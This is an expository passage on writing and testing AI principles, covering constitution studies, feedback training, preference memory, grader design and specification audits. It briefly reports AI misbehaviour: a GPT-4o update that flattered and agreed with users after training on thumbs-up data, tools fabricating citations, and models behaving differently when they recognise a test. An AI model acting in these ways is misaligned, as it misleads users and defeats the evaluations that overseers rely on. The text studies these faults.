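Some principles change behaviour much more than others. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, studied this with a tool that helps engineers find hazards in systems such as automatic brakes. They wrote 21 principles for the tool. One forbids it to invent safety standards and requires it to mark every standard it cites for the engineer to verify. Another requires testable conditions, such as a warning within 200 milliseconds, in place of "the system should be safe".

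They then wrote 20 requests intended to make the tool misbehave, for example by fabricating a citation or sounding overconfident. They hadn't used these requests when writing the principles. They ran each one three times under five sets of instructions and scored the responses from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (fully safe).

The average score was 1.03 with no principles and 1.05 with a general list from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, not a detectable improvement. The 21 specific principles raised the average to 1.85, and the share of fully safe responses rose from 10% to 80%. Adding the general list to the specific one made no significant difference.

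Length doesn't explain why the specific list worked better, since the general list had 58 principles. A more likely reason is that a model can accept that it should be honest without applying this to a plausible standard number it hasn't checked.

The experiment used only twenty requests, though, all for a single kind of task. The researchers wrote both the principles and the scoring rubric, and the requests mostly target the same faults as the principles, including fabrication and overconfidence. No safety engineers scored the responses independently. The experiment is good evidence that naming a fault helps prevent it, but it doesn't show how well the specific principles would work against a fault that nobody had thought to name.

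General principles may have more effect when used in training. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier work by Kundu and colleagues, in which a few principles about what is good for humanity produced a relatively harmless assistant, while specific principles gave finer control.

Kyrychenko and colleagues studied how principles are worded. They had a small model, Llama-3-8B, choose between two responses in 1,800 conversations, following one of 185 principles at a time, and compared its choices with people's. The odds of a match were 27% higher with principles that describe what a response should do, such as "choose the response that is most reliable", than with principles that describe what it should avoid. The effect is modest, since if a negatively worded principle matched 55% of people's choices, a positively worded one would match about 61%. Principles about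 behaviour also did slightly better than principles about character traits.

The pattern was different when the researchers fine-tuned a model on Anthropic's 58 principles and compared its answers with the original model's on each principle. The fine-tuned model did best on several negatively worded principles about caution, winning 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62% on being careful with medical advice. It won only 26% on being friendly and 25% on putting humanity first. Across all 58 principles it won 45.5%, so the original model's answers fitted the constitution slightly better on average.

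Kyrychenko and colleagues think that models handle concrete prohibitions more easily than abstract aims, but the training data could also explain the results. All the conversations came from a dataset about harmlessness, which probably taught the model to be cautious, and cautious answers seldom look friendlier. Wording can't fully explain the results, because the worst one, 23%, was for a negatively worded principle about ethical sensitivity. Llama-3-8B also judged these comparisons, and a stronger judge might have interpreted the abstract principles differently.

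Developers can keep the list of principles short. A second model trained on only 15 of the 58 principles did about as well on safety tests and was better at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers. Developers can also use code instead of the model to check any rules that code can verify. Tetteh and colleagues built eight automatic checks into their tool, one of which flags vague words such as "adequate" in a safety requirement. If a check finds an error, the tool won't produce a PDF for distribution unless the engineer records a reason for overriding the check.

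### When a correction spreads too far

A model can still apply a specific principle in the wrong context. Suppose a user tells an assistant not to use emojis in emails to their boss, and it also stops using them in messages to friends. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, call this overgeneralisation. It is easy to miss, because the user checks whether the emails to their boss have improved and may not connect the change in other messages with the earlier correction.

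Stephan and colleagues propose a training method, C3PO, that teaches a model both where to apply a piece of feedback and where to ignore it. Take the feedback that specific Python coding questions should get only code, with no explanation:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of requests where the feedback might matter, and writes requests to which it applies, such as how to write a basic queue in Python.
2. GPT-4 also writes near misses, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing dataset.
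3. The model that is to learn the feedback answers everything as it normally would. For the requests in the first step, it also revises its answer to follow the feedback.
4. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers in the first group and to keep its original answers in the others.

The training minimises a sum of three losses, where a loss is a number that falls as the model does what the training wants:

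L = L(prefer the revision where the feedback applies) + λ₁ L(keep the old answer to unrelated requests) + λ₂ L(keep the old answer to near misses)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control how strongly the training protects the old behaviour.

The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B with 100 pieces of feedback. They wrote half, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. S_in is the gain in following the feedback where it applies, and S_out is the size of the change where it doesn't. The overall score is (S_in + 1 − S_out) / 2, so a perfect method would score 1 and a model that ignored the feedback would score 0.5.

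| Method | S_in (higher is better) | S_out (lower is better) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Preference training without the other requests | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

The prompt produced the largest improvement where the user wanted the feedback applied, but it changed behaviour nearly as much where they didn't, even though it included an instruction to use the feedback only when relevant. Asking the model to consider relevance first made it less likely to apply the feedback in both cases. C3PO produced a smaller improvement than the prompt but prevented most of the unwanted change.

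Current models are much better than Mistral-7B at recognising when an instruction applies, so the figures for prompting are probably out of date. But users often don't specify an instruction's scope. Many people would just write "drop the emojis" rather than "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". GPT-4 would then have to infer which requests the instruction covers without being told, and C3PO would train the model on the result, even if it was wrong.

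C3PO stores what it learns from each piece of feedback in a separate small set of added parameters. Stephan and colleagues added these sets together for ten pairs of feedback, and both pieces worked about as well as they had separately. Leaving out a correction's parameters would presumably remove it, which would make fine-tuning easier to undo. However, these tests combined only two pieces of feedback at a time, and a regular user might accumulate dozens of corrections.

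Later methods also train on the text of critiques. The 2026 survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* describes training on a request, a critique of the first answer and a corrected answer, so that the model learns how a critique should change what it writes. The survey warns that a model trained this way may learn to follow every critique, including mistaken ones. If a user insists that a correct sum is wrong, the model should check the sum before changing its answer.

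### How a one-time choice becomes a default

Memory can extend a preference over time as well as across contexts. The traveller who said JFK was fine if it saved at least $100 was answering a question about one conference. If the agent saves the remark as "accepts JFK for savings of $100 or more", it leaves out that the remark was about that conference.

Long and Chilton explain the resulting drift towards JFK with structuration theory, a sociological account of how rules shape people's actions, which in turn keep the rules in place. After five bookings, the agent has a record of five JFK flights, but the traveller weighed the money against the longer journey only once.

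Long and Chilton want the agent to ask now and then whether an editable preference like this should stay, and an expiry date would be one way to decide when. The agent could store the preference as follows:

- **Rule:** propose JFK if it saves at least $100 compared with LaGuardia
- **Scope:** the conference in Alexandria
- **Source:** the traveller's reply to a proposed LaGuardia flight
- **Expires:** after this booking, unless the traveller extends it

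When the traveller plans the next trip, the agent would have to ask or start again from LaGuardia. If the traveller extends the rule for six months, accepting a JFK flight during that time shouldn't extend it further, because accepting a default is weak evidence of a preference. The traveller could also change the $100 to $150 without explaining to the agent why $100 was wrong.

Expiry seems to suit trade-offs that depend on circumstances, and permissions such as paying with the user's personal card, where asking the user again is a smaller problem than spending their money under an outdated permission. It doesn't suit everything an assistant remembers. A record of a peanut allergy should not lapse because the user failed to answer a reminder, and someone with 40 saved preferences won't want to renew each of them twice a year.

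Deleting an entry may also fail to remove its effects. An agent that can read past bookings might infer again from the five flights that the traveller prefers JFK. To avoid this, it would need to record that the traveller withdrew the preference, or stop treating those bookings as evidence.

### Training directly on approval

All of these routes start from written text. A company can also train a model without it, to produce whatever users approve of. Through ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, users supply more judgements than any group of hired raters could.

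In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's account, published in early May, the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It also found that memory sometimes made the problem worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

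OpenAI's tests had not caught this. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, and the company released the new version.

The Model Spec of the time already included a principle against sycophancy, but the reward used in training conflicted with it, and the reward changed the model. OpenAI responded through two of the routes, first editing the system prompt, which reduced the harm quickly, and then restoring the previous model, which took about a day.

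Developers still have good reason to learn from users. According to one of the 2026 studies of user feedback discussed earlier, users notice mistakes that a model misses when it reviews its own conversation. They also bring tasks and tastes that no one writing a constitution would have thought of. A company that ignored its users would have only the opinions of its own staff and raters.

The argument against training on user approval is that a thumbs-up doesn't record why the user approved. A user can approve of an answer because it is correct, because it is kind, or because it praises their business plan, and they usually press the button before they learn whether the plan works. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* orders training methods by how much of a verbal judgement they keep, from the full critique down to a single number. A thumbs-up is at the bottom of that scale from the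 start, so nobody can later recover the user's reason from it. Training on these ratings also changes the model for everyone who uses it, including people who would have preferred to hear that the plan was bad.

A company can get some of the benefit with less of this risk by using the method for extracting rules from user logs to turn feedback into written rules before training on them. If "be enthusiastic about the user's ideas" were on the list, a reviewer could remove it. This only works if someone reads the list, and even then the reviewer might well approve a milder version, such as "be encouraging".

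## How people judge outputs and settle their criteria

Critiques, edits and thumbs-up ratings are only as good as the judgements they are based on. To judge an output, a person has to find out what it contains and know what they want from it. People often work out what they want only while they are judging.

### Checking an output and understanding it

A user can verify that an output does what they wanted without understanding how it works. Suppose the owner of a flower shop asks a model for a program that plans delivery routes. She can run it on last week's orders and compare the total distance with what her driver covered. If the new routes are shorter and reach every address, the program has passed her test, and she hasn't had to read any code. But she doesn't know why the routes are shorter, so she can't predict what the program will do on a day when a bridge closes.

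A user may still be able to check a model's work when it goes beyond their expertise, because checking a result often takes less skill than producing it. But to understand the work, the user needs an explanation that builds on ideas they already have, so the more advanced the work is, the longer the explanation must be or the more it must leave out. The shop owner might not finish a long explanation of the routing method, and she couldn't tell whether a short one left out anything important.

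Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, warns that AI systems may produce work that people can't understand or evaluate directly, and suggests using other models to summarise it and mark possible problems. Even verification requires some understanding. A proof checker, a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules, can certify a proof that nobody understands, but a person still has to recognise that the formal statement expresses the theorem they wanted to prove.

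The main aids to judgement are tests, comparisons, explanations and links from claims to evidence. Tests suit outputs that a computer can run or measure, such as code, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. Shi discusses DxHF, a comparison interface in which a model breaks two responses into separate claims and connects those about the same point, so the reader doesn't have to keep two long texts in mind.

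Explanations give a person something specific to disagree with, but they can also persuade. *LeanSide* (2026), which presents a system for working on mathematical proofs with a model, cites research suggesting that fluent explanations make wrong conclusions harder to reject, and that people may become more confident after accepting bad advice. Links let a reader check a claim against its source, but the reader has to open the source and look for the passage, because a real page on the right subject may not contain the claim.

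### How EvalGen chooses graders

A developer whose application produces thousands of outputs can't read them all, so many developers use an LLM judge or code. They then have to find out whether this grader grades as they would. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool for this called EvalGen. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and proposes yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply stays under a word limit. The developer edits, deletes or adds criteria, and chooses whether code or a language model should check each one.
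2. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate graders, which are either short programs or prompts for an LLM judge. The software runs them on all the outputs.
3. In the meantime, the developer marks some of the outputs good or bad.
4. For each criterion, the software keeps the candidate that agrees best with the developer's grades. It then displays a report card with the level of agreement.

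Two numbers measure agreement. Coverage, C, is the share of bad outputs that a grader fails. The false failure rate, F, is the share of good outputs that it fails. The software combines them in a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is poor:

alignment = 2C(1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

(The paper's main text describes a mean of C and F, but its published scores fit this formula.)

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without human input, on two applications whose outputs they had graded by hand. Human input clearly helped on 100 product descriptions, where EvalGen caught 73% of the bad ones with four graders and SPADE caught 49% with nine, both with a false failure rate of 39%. On notes extracted from 84 conversations between doctors and patients, both tools caught only 33% of the bad notes, although EvalGen needed three graders instead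 of five. A common fault in the bad notes was that they contained personal information.

### Criteria drift

Nine people who build applications on language models then used EvalGen to check a model that picks up to three well-known people or things out of a social media post. Eight liked the criteria GPT-4 suggested. The participants disagreed about whether the finished graders matched their own grades, giving ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

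Much of the participants' doubt was about the grades themselves. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants at first failed any output with an item that wasn't a proper noun, but later wanted only most of the items to be proper nouns.

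In an invented example of how drift can affect earlier grades, a developer starts with the criterion "every item is a proper noun" and grades three outputs in order.

| Output | Items the model picked out | First grade | Grade after seeing the third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nike, London Marathon, running | Bad | Good |
| 2 | Starbucks, coffee, rain | Bad | Bad |
| 3 | Japan, Red Cross, earthquake | Good | Good |

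The third output breaks the rule, but the post is about an earthquake and the developer wants that word on the list. So she passes the output and changes the criterion to "most items are proper nouns". Two of the three items in the first output are proper nouns, so it now passes too, but the second output still fails.

Suppose EvalGen has two candidate graders, a strict one for the old rule and a lenient one for the new rule. If the developer forgets to regrade the first output, the lenient grader appears to catch only one of two bad outputs, a coverage of 50%. Once she corrects the grade, its coverage is 100%. If she had instead failed the third output just to be consistent, as one participant in the study twice admitted doing, the strict grader would catch all three "bad" outputs and the lenient one only one. EvalGen would then select the grader for the rule she no longer wants.

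People can set some criteria beforehand, such as a word limit or a ban on personal information. Other criteria concern failures that nobody has imagined yet, and a new model or an edited prompt can introduce more such failures. People also leave out details because they don't realise that a rule can be read in two ways. In one study, all the participants wanted no hashtags in the output. One meant that the model shouldn't pick out Nike at all if the post said "#Nike", while another only wanted the # sign removed. Both got the same grader, which looked for the # sign.

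A study of nine people working for up to 40 minutes can't establish that criteria never settle. But Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled them, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme after reading some assignments, and to courts that keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive.

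This adaptation can also be a bad sign. A developer who relaxes "every" to "most" in a criterion may have discovered what she wanted, or she may have got used to a model that can't do better, and the new grades look the same either way. Recording the reason for each change, or showing both rules to a colleague who hasn't seen the outputs, would help distinguish the two. Changing the criteria also complicates automated audits against a specification, because results from before and after the change aren't comparable.

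### Letting rules and examples change together

In EvalGen, a participant who thought of a new criterion while grading had to finish the process and start again. Later tools let people revise rules and examples together.

*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* gives the example of a bank's chatbot that should discuss only finance. A model writes questions that the chatbot might handle badly under its current instructions, such as how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs. If the chatbot refuses because the question mentions jobs, the developer marks the refusal as wrong and gives a reason. The model then writes three similar questions to test how widely the reason applies, and proposes a change to the instructions. The labelled questions join a test set, and the software runs each new version of the instructions on the whole set.

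Sixteen university students used this tool to write instructions for moderating comments on one website, and a plain editor to do the same for another. They had up to ten minutes for each and then judged 20 real comments themselves. The model's decisions matched their judgements better with the tool than with the plain editor (F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.56). With the tool, participants also built larger test sets, averaging 14 examples instead of 8, and found failures in 52% of these examples instead of 27%.

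The plain editor had no AI assistance, so the study doesn't separate the effect of the loop from the effect of having a model write examples and revisions. The students also judged the 20 comments after using each tool, so the full tool may have moved their standards towards the model's decisions, as well as the reverse.

In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced the students with artificial moderators whose rules never changed. The instructions led to the right decision in 41% of cases at the start and 59% after seven rounds, with no further gain in an eighth. Writing instructions that a model applies correctly is evidently hard even when the moderator's rules stay fixed.

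A single score also gives a person little to dispute, a problem Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) address in *EVALET*. Their tool, Evalet, has an LLM judge pick out the fragments of an output that matter for a criterion, describe what each fragment does and rate it as positive or negative. In an explanation of T cells (a kind of immune cell) for a young child, the cells are "shooting their special microscopic guns". This counts as personification under a criterion about engagement and as war imagery under one about age-appropriateness. The output's score is the share of its fragments rated positive. Users can overrule a rating or exclude a kind of fragment, and the judge uses these corrections as examples in later evaluations.

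Ten people who had worked on projects with language models reviewed an LLM judge's evaluations of horror stories and advertisements. They saw the judge's ratings of separate fragments of each output for one task, and whole-output scores with justifications for the other. They found an average of 3.4 problems in the judge's evaluations with fragments and 2.3 without, a statistically significant difference. They found fewer problems in the stories and advertisements themselves with fragments (2.7, compared with 3.6 without), but this difference could be chance. Rating fragments separately can also lose context, as when the judge marked several harmless sentences as harmful in an answer about how to stab a balloon.

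The tool by Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, starts without any criteria. Attune, as they call it, scores a collection of texts, such as patient records by severity of injury. A model compares a sample of the possible pairs, picks the more severe case or declares a tie, and gives its reasons. Attune extracts criteria from these reasons. It then chooses the scores that minimise

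Σₖ wₖvₖ

where vₖ is 1 if the scores contradict comparison k and 0 if they don't. The weight wₖ is twice as large for a tie as for a win. Finally, Attune derives rules that describe the patients in each score group, such as that they are unresponsive.

A clinician who thinks a patient belongs in group 3 can drag the record there. Attune treats this score as fixed and recalculates the others around it. The clinician can also edit a rule, add or remove a criterion, or change how many patients should be in each group. One risk is that a later record can change the clinician's mind about an earlier one, whose score presumably stays fixed unless they remember to move it.

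On 86 simulated patients, Attune matched the experts' scores 60% of the time without feedback, compared with 36% for an ordinary scoring prompt. Given the same written guidelines, Attune reached 86% and an optimised prompt reached 78%. The researchers translated the guidelines into Attune's criteria by hand, which may have helped it.

Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation also tried Attune, with no other tool for comparison. On average, they rated both the quality of the scores and their own control at 4 out of 5. They checked the criteria early, seldom returned to them, and made later changes mostly through rules, examples and chat. The criteria may have settled sooner because they were derived from the data, but the experts may also have accepted a plausible list too readily.

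Shi proposes a five-stage reference model for comparing such interfaces. The software selects outputs, transforms them into a form that people can take in, and displays them. People then explore the outputs and give feedback. Shi applies the model to six other interfaces, but it also fits EvalGen and the later tools.

| Stage | EvalGen | Co-Evolution | Evalet | Attune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | A sample of outputs to grade | New inputs that may expose gaps in the instructions | All the outputs the user uploads | All the records |
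| Transformation | None for grading | Pairs of old and new responses | Fragments with descriptions and ratings | Scores, criteria and rules |
| Display | One output at a time, then a report card | A growing test set | A map of similar fragments | Groups of records by score |
| Exploration | Candidate graders and their results | Similar cases around a failure | The text behind each fragment | The rules for a group and the effects of a change |
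| Feedback | Criteria and grades | Labels, reasons and instructions | Criteria, ratings and exclusions | Scores, rules, criteria and group sizes |

With Co-Evolution, the person's feedback changes the application's instructions, whereas with the other three it changes only the grading. All four can bring a grader into line with a person's opinion, but none checks outputs against outside evidence, so the grader may learn to pass a false claim that the person believes.

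The tools also differ in whether people judge before or after they see the software's verdict. EvalGen collects people's grades before it shows any grader's verdict. Evalet and Attune show their verdicts first, as does Co-Evolution when it reruns the test set. Showing the verdict first makes it easier for people to go along with it.

### Reasoning laid out for the reader

Mathematical problems have right answers, so researchers can use them to test whether an aid improves people's judgement or only makes judging more pleasant. Schröppel (2026) used such problems in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to test reasoning traces written for users. Each step in a trace has its own goal, premises and result, so users can check it separately. Clicking on a step highlights the earlier ones it depends on. If users find a mistake, they can comment on that step,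 and the model redoes the work from there. Users can check whether the argument holds even if the trace doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

Schröppel recruited 122 people online and kept 80 after excluding those who failed attention checks or repeatedly copied text. Of these, 37 saw structured traces and 43 saw ordinary ones. Each person judged four answers by Llama-3.3-70B, two right and two wrong, and gave feedback on those they thought were wrong.

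| Measure | Structured traces | Ordinary traces | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 | Yes |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 | No |
| Judgement accuracy | 62% | 68% | No |
| Correction likelihood | 36% | 60% | No |

Judgement accuracy is the share of the model's first answers that people correctly classified as right or wrong. Correction likelihood is the share of wrong answers that became right after a person's feedback.

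The improvements in ease of use and usefulness were modest. Based on the published statistics, a random person from the structured group would rate ease of use higher than a random person from the other group about 63% of the time, and usefulness higher about 61% of the time, counting ties as half. No difference would be 50%. The accuracy results are too uncertain to show that the structure reduced accuracy, because the standard errors are compatible with anything from a loss of about 17 percentage points to a gain of about 5.

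Correction likelihood is even less certain, because it covers only 13 people in the structured group and 24 in the other. The rest, 65% of the structured group and 44% of the other, recognised neither wrong answer and approved both, so they had nothing to correct. The difference between those percentages could be due to chance. Approving every answer would have given an accuracy of 50%, and neither group did much better than that.

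Schröppel suggests that the length of the structured traces may have offset their benefits. They were about three times as long as the ordinary ones because each step repeats the context it needs. The experiment covers only word problems and online participants with little at stake. A professional checking a real decision might use the structure differently.

### Trust that matches the system

People have calibrated reliance on a system when they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. More trust can be appropriate if the system is reliable. Higher overall accuracy in users' judgements doesn't prove that their reliance has improved. Suppose 80 out of 100 answers are right. Without an aid, a user accepts 64 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, and so judges 74 correctly. With an aid that makes answers look more convincing, they accept 76 right answers and 15 wrong ones,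 and so judge 81 correctly. Their accuracy has risen, but they also accept five more wrong answers. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm those errors do.

In Schröppel's experiment, people found the structured traces more useful but didn't judge any better with them, and they didn't report significantly more trust. This only partly supports critics' worry that convenient aids raise trust more than accuracy.

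The Evalet study supports such aids better, because participants caught more of the judge's mistakes when they could see fragments. With only whole-output scores, one participant relied on the judge with little checking, moving on whenever a perfect score came with a sensible summary, while another dismissed the judge and ignored its justifications altogether. One participant said the fragments hadn't increased trust but had made it "easier to verify my trust". These accounts come from interviews, though, and Kim and colleagues don't report whether people accepted correct evaluations more often than incorrect ones.

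Designers can reduce the risk by asking for the person's verdict before showing the software's. They can also slip in a few outputs with known errors and tell users how many they caught. This would give users a better idea of their own reliability than a rating of how useful the aid felt.

### Who does the work

As with repairs to a biased companion, a model maker can leave the work of grading and correcting outputs to users instead of improving the model. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, use the term alignment debt for the burden on users when an AI system doesn't fit their circumstances. They surveyed 411 AI users, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria, about their problems with AI tools. They could sort the answers of 385 people into four kinds of debt:

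| Kind of debt | Example | Share of the 385 users |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | The tool misunderstands the user's accent | 51.9% |
| Infrastructural | Answers take too long to load | 43.1% |
| Epistemic | The tool gives wrong answers or no sources | 33.8% |
| Interaction | The user struggles to write prompts | 14.0% |

All 385 users had at least one kind of debt, partly because the researchers had left out 26 people who chose only a privacy concern or "other". Respondents were mostly young and highly educated, and many came through social media, so the percentages may not hold for all AI users in either country. Oyemike and colleagues plausibly argue that people with worse connections or less English probably have more trouble, but the survey doesn't test this.

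About 85% of respondents said they check AI outputs against other sources, most often through Google. The share was 91.5% among people with epistemic debt and 80.8% among those without it. People with infrastructural debt were slightly less likely than others to say they check (80.7% compared with 87.2%). This could be due to chance, but a real difference would make sense because checking requires an internet connection. The survey didn't measure how long the checks took or whether they caught any errors.

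One reply to the objection is that nobody else can do some of this work. If people discover their criteria by grading, a company can't settle those criteria in advance. Tools can also make the work less burdensome. EvalGen's users graded outputs while they waited for the software, and all but one thought this a good use of their time. Frequent checking may even reflect calibrated reliance, since people who see more wrong answers ought to check more.

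These replies are convincing when the work is deciding what one wants, but not when a model misunderstands Kenyan accents, since its maker could improve it for everyone at once. Grading outputs also doesn't speed up a slow connection. Oyemike and colleagues recommend interfaces that adapt to limited bandwidth and want governments to include the burden on users in their AI strategies.

Better design could also help the people who find checking hardest. Someone who pays for mobile data by the megabyte may get more from an answer that quotes the relevant passage than from a link to a page that takes a minute to load. The software would have to copy the passage from the source, because a quotation generated by the model might not appear there.

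## Testing whether a model keeps to its principles

Suppose the firm behind the cooking assistant adds a principle to its standing instructions: ask about allergies before proposing a meal plan. Someone tests this in three conversations, and the assistant asks every time. The firm now knows that the model can follow the principle, but not how often it will do so with thousands of users.

### What a test needs

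A test of adherence needs a principle, cases where it applies, a grader, a rule for what counts as a pass, and some cases that nobody used while writing the principle.

The principle has to be specific enough that two people would recognise the same violation. "Be mindful of dietary needs" is too vague, because one grader might count suggesting a salad as mindful, while another might expect the model to ask about nuts.

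Test cases have to include the condition that triggers the principle, and the grader has to see it. Shergadwala (2026) points out in *The Stability Trap* that when a rule has the form "if X, do Y" and Y is missing, a judge that sees only the output can't tell whether the model ignored the rule or X never happened. The cooking assistant may have skipped the question about allergies because the user had already mentioned a nut allergy. Shergadwala therefore left such rules out of the tests, but a firm that wants to test them can give the grader the whole conversation. The firm should also include requests where the question would be out of place, such as how long to boil an egg, to find out whether the assistant asks about allergies whenever a user mentions food.

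The pass rule defines what counts as success before anyone looks at the results. For example, the firm has to decide whether the assistant passes if it proposes a plan and asks about allergies in the last line.

Finally, if the firm reworded the principle until the assistant passed on 20 conversations, a perfect score on those 20 says little about how it will do on others, so the firm needs to test it on new ones. Even then, testing one principle at a time doesn't cover the executor problem, which is how the model combines several principles that conflict.

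### How grader error changes the result

Suppose the firm collects 200 new conversations and has a language model grade them. The assistant complied in 180 of them, so its true adherence rate is 90%. The grader wrongly fails 10% of the compliant conversations and wrongly passes 30% of the violations.

| | Grader passes it | Grader fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant complied | 162 | 18 | 180 |
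| Assistant broke the rule | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

The measured adherence is 168 out of 200, or 84%, and more than half of the violations that the grader reports are false alarms. In general, if a is the true rate, f the share of compliant outputs that the grader fails and m the share of violations that it misses,

measured rate = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)m

Grader error also shrinks measured differences in compliance. If the firm improves the assistant until it complies 95% of the time, the measured rate rises only from 84% to 87%. If the firm instead switches to a grader that wrongly fails 5% of compliant conversations, the measured rate rises from 84% to 88.5%, although the assistant hasn't changed.

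If people have graded a sample by hand, the firm can use it to estimate f and m and then solve for a. Here (0.84 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.30) gives the true rate of 90%. A single agreement rate isn't enough to make this correction. The grader agrees with the truth in 176 of the 200 conversations, or 88%, but a useless grader that passes everything would agree in 90%.

Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which compares the graders' observed agreement with the agreement they would reach by chance if they passed and failed outputs at the same overall rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The useless grader scores 0 and the real one scores 0.47. Even with a perfect grader, randomly sampling conversations adds about four percentage points of uncertainty either way.

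### How model makers test themselves

OpenAI published a test of this kind in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 specific clauses of the Model Spec. In one, a developer has told "HaikuBot" to answer only with a single haiku, no matter what, and a user asks for three to choose from. Under the conversation's short rubric, only a single haiku complies.

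Models helped write the conversations and rubrics, and at least one researcher reviewed each conversation. The team also wrote sample responses, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked whether grading with the rubric matched their labels. GPT-5 Thinking then used the Spec, the conversation and the rubric to score each of the tested models' responses five times on a scale from 1 to 7. A response passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

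| Model | Responses that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. Every conversation counts equally, so a lapse in tone lowers the score as much as dangerous advice does. The mix of conversations also doesn't match what people ask in practice, so GPT-5.4 Thinking's 13% failure rate isn't an estimate of how often it breaks the Spec in ordinary use. The conversations are simple and contain no trick questions, images or work by agents. Part of the rise since GPT-4o was to be expected, because the Spec changed after OpenAI trained the older models.

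GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader, got the highest score. With 596 conversations, its two-point lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be chance, but a model may also give higher scores to answers like its own. Grading the same responses with another company's model would help to separate these two explanations. The test predates the October 2026 revision of the Spec, so it doesn't show how well any model follows the new text.

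Both companies have also worked on making tests resemble real use, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual, or differently. In Anthropic's tool Petri, an auditor model holds conversations with the model being tested. The researchers found the auditors doing things that would never happen in real use. To make the conversations more realistic, the researchers added specific names and places, removed wording that implied nobody was watching, made opportunities for bad behaviour subtler and moved them later in the conversation. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI describes a pilot that estimated how often safety problems would occur after release, using conversations representative of recent ChatGPT-style traffic with identifying details removed. This comes closer to the rate users would experience, but outsiders can't rerun the test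 because the conversations are private.

### An audit from outside

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford and Virginia Tech audited models from several companies. They start from the modest requirement that a company's model should satisfy the company's own specification, at least when the company's model is the judge. They call this three-way consistency between the specification, the model's answers and the model's judgements.

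SpecEval uses language models in three roles. The test-maker writes requests that probe one statement in a specification, the candidate answers them, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 for compliance. For the statement that the model should be "rationally optimistic", the test-maker proposes a situation, such as a student failing an exam, and then writes the student's message. It uses the judge's scores to choose which situations to explore next. The researchers used GPT-4.1 in all three roles while building the test.

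They kept 20 requests per statement, chosen to produce a range of good and bad answers, and checked a small random sample by hand for quality and realism. This gave 2,360 requests:

| Specification | Statements | Requests | Three-way consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 constitution | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, April 2025 | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google's rules for Sparrow, 2022 | 23 | 460 | 64.0% |

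The audit covered 16 models. Some came from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Ahmed and colleagues tested these against the other companies' documents. Each judge read the statement with examples of good and bad answers, then answered true or false.

These percentages can't be used to rank the three companies, because each company's models were tested on different statements and requests and scored by a different judge. The researchers also used GPT-4.1's answers to select difficult requests, which may have made the test harder for OpenAI's models than for others. Google's low score is especially hard to interpret, because Sparrow was a research chatbot from 2022 and Google may never have meant its Gemini models to follow Sparrow's rules.

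Three-way consistency is more informative when a model fails than when it passes. If GPT-4.1 writes an answer and then judges that it breaks OpenAI's rules, the company has a problem to explain. If the answer passes, it may be fine, or the model may have made the same mistake in writing and judging it. A model that mistakes flattery for encouragement would write flattering answers and approve them. Averaging the verdicts of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave similar results, so favouritism towards a company's own model probably had little effect, but all three judges could still make the same mistakes.

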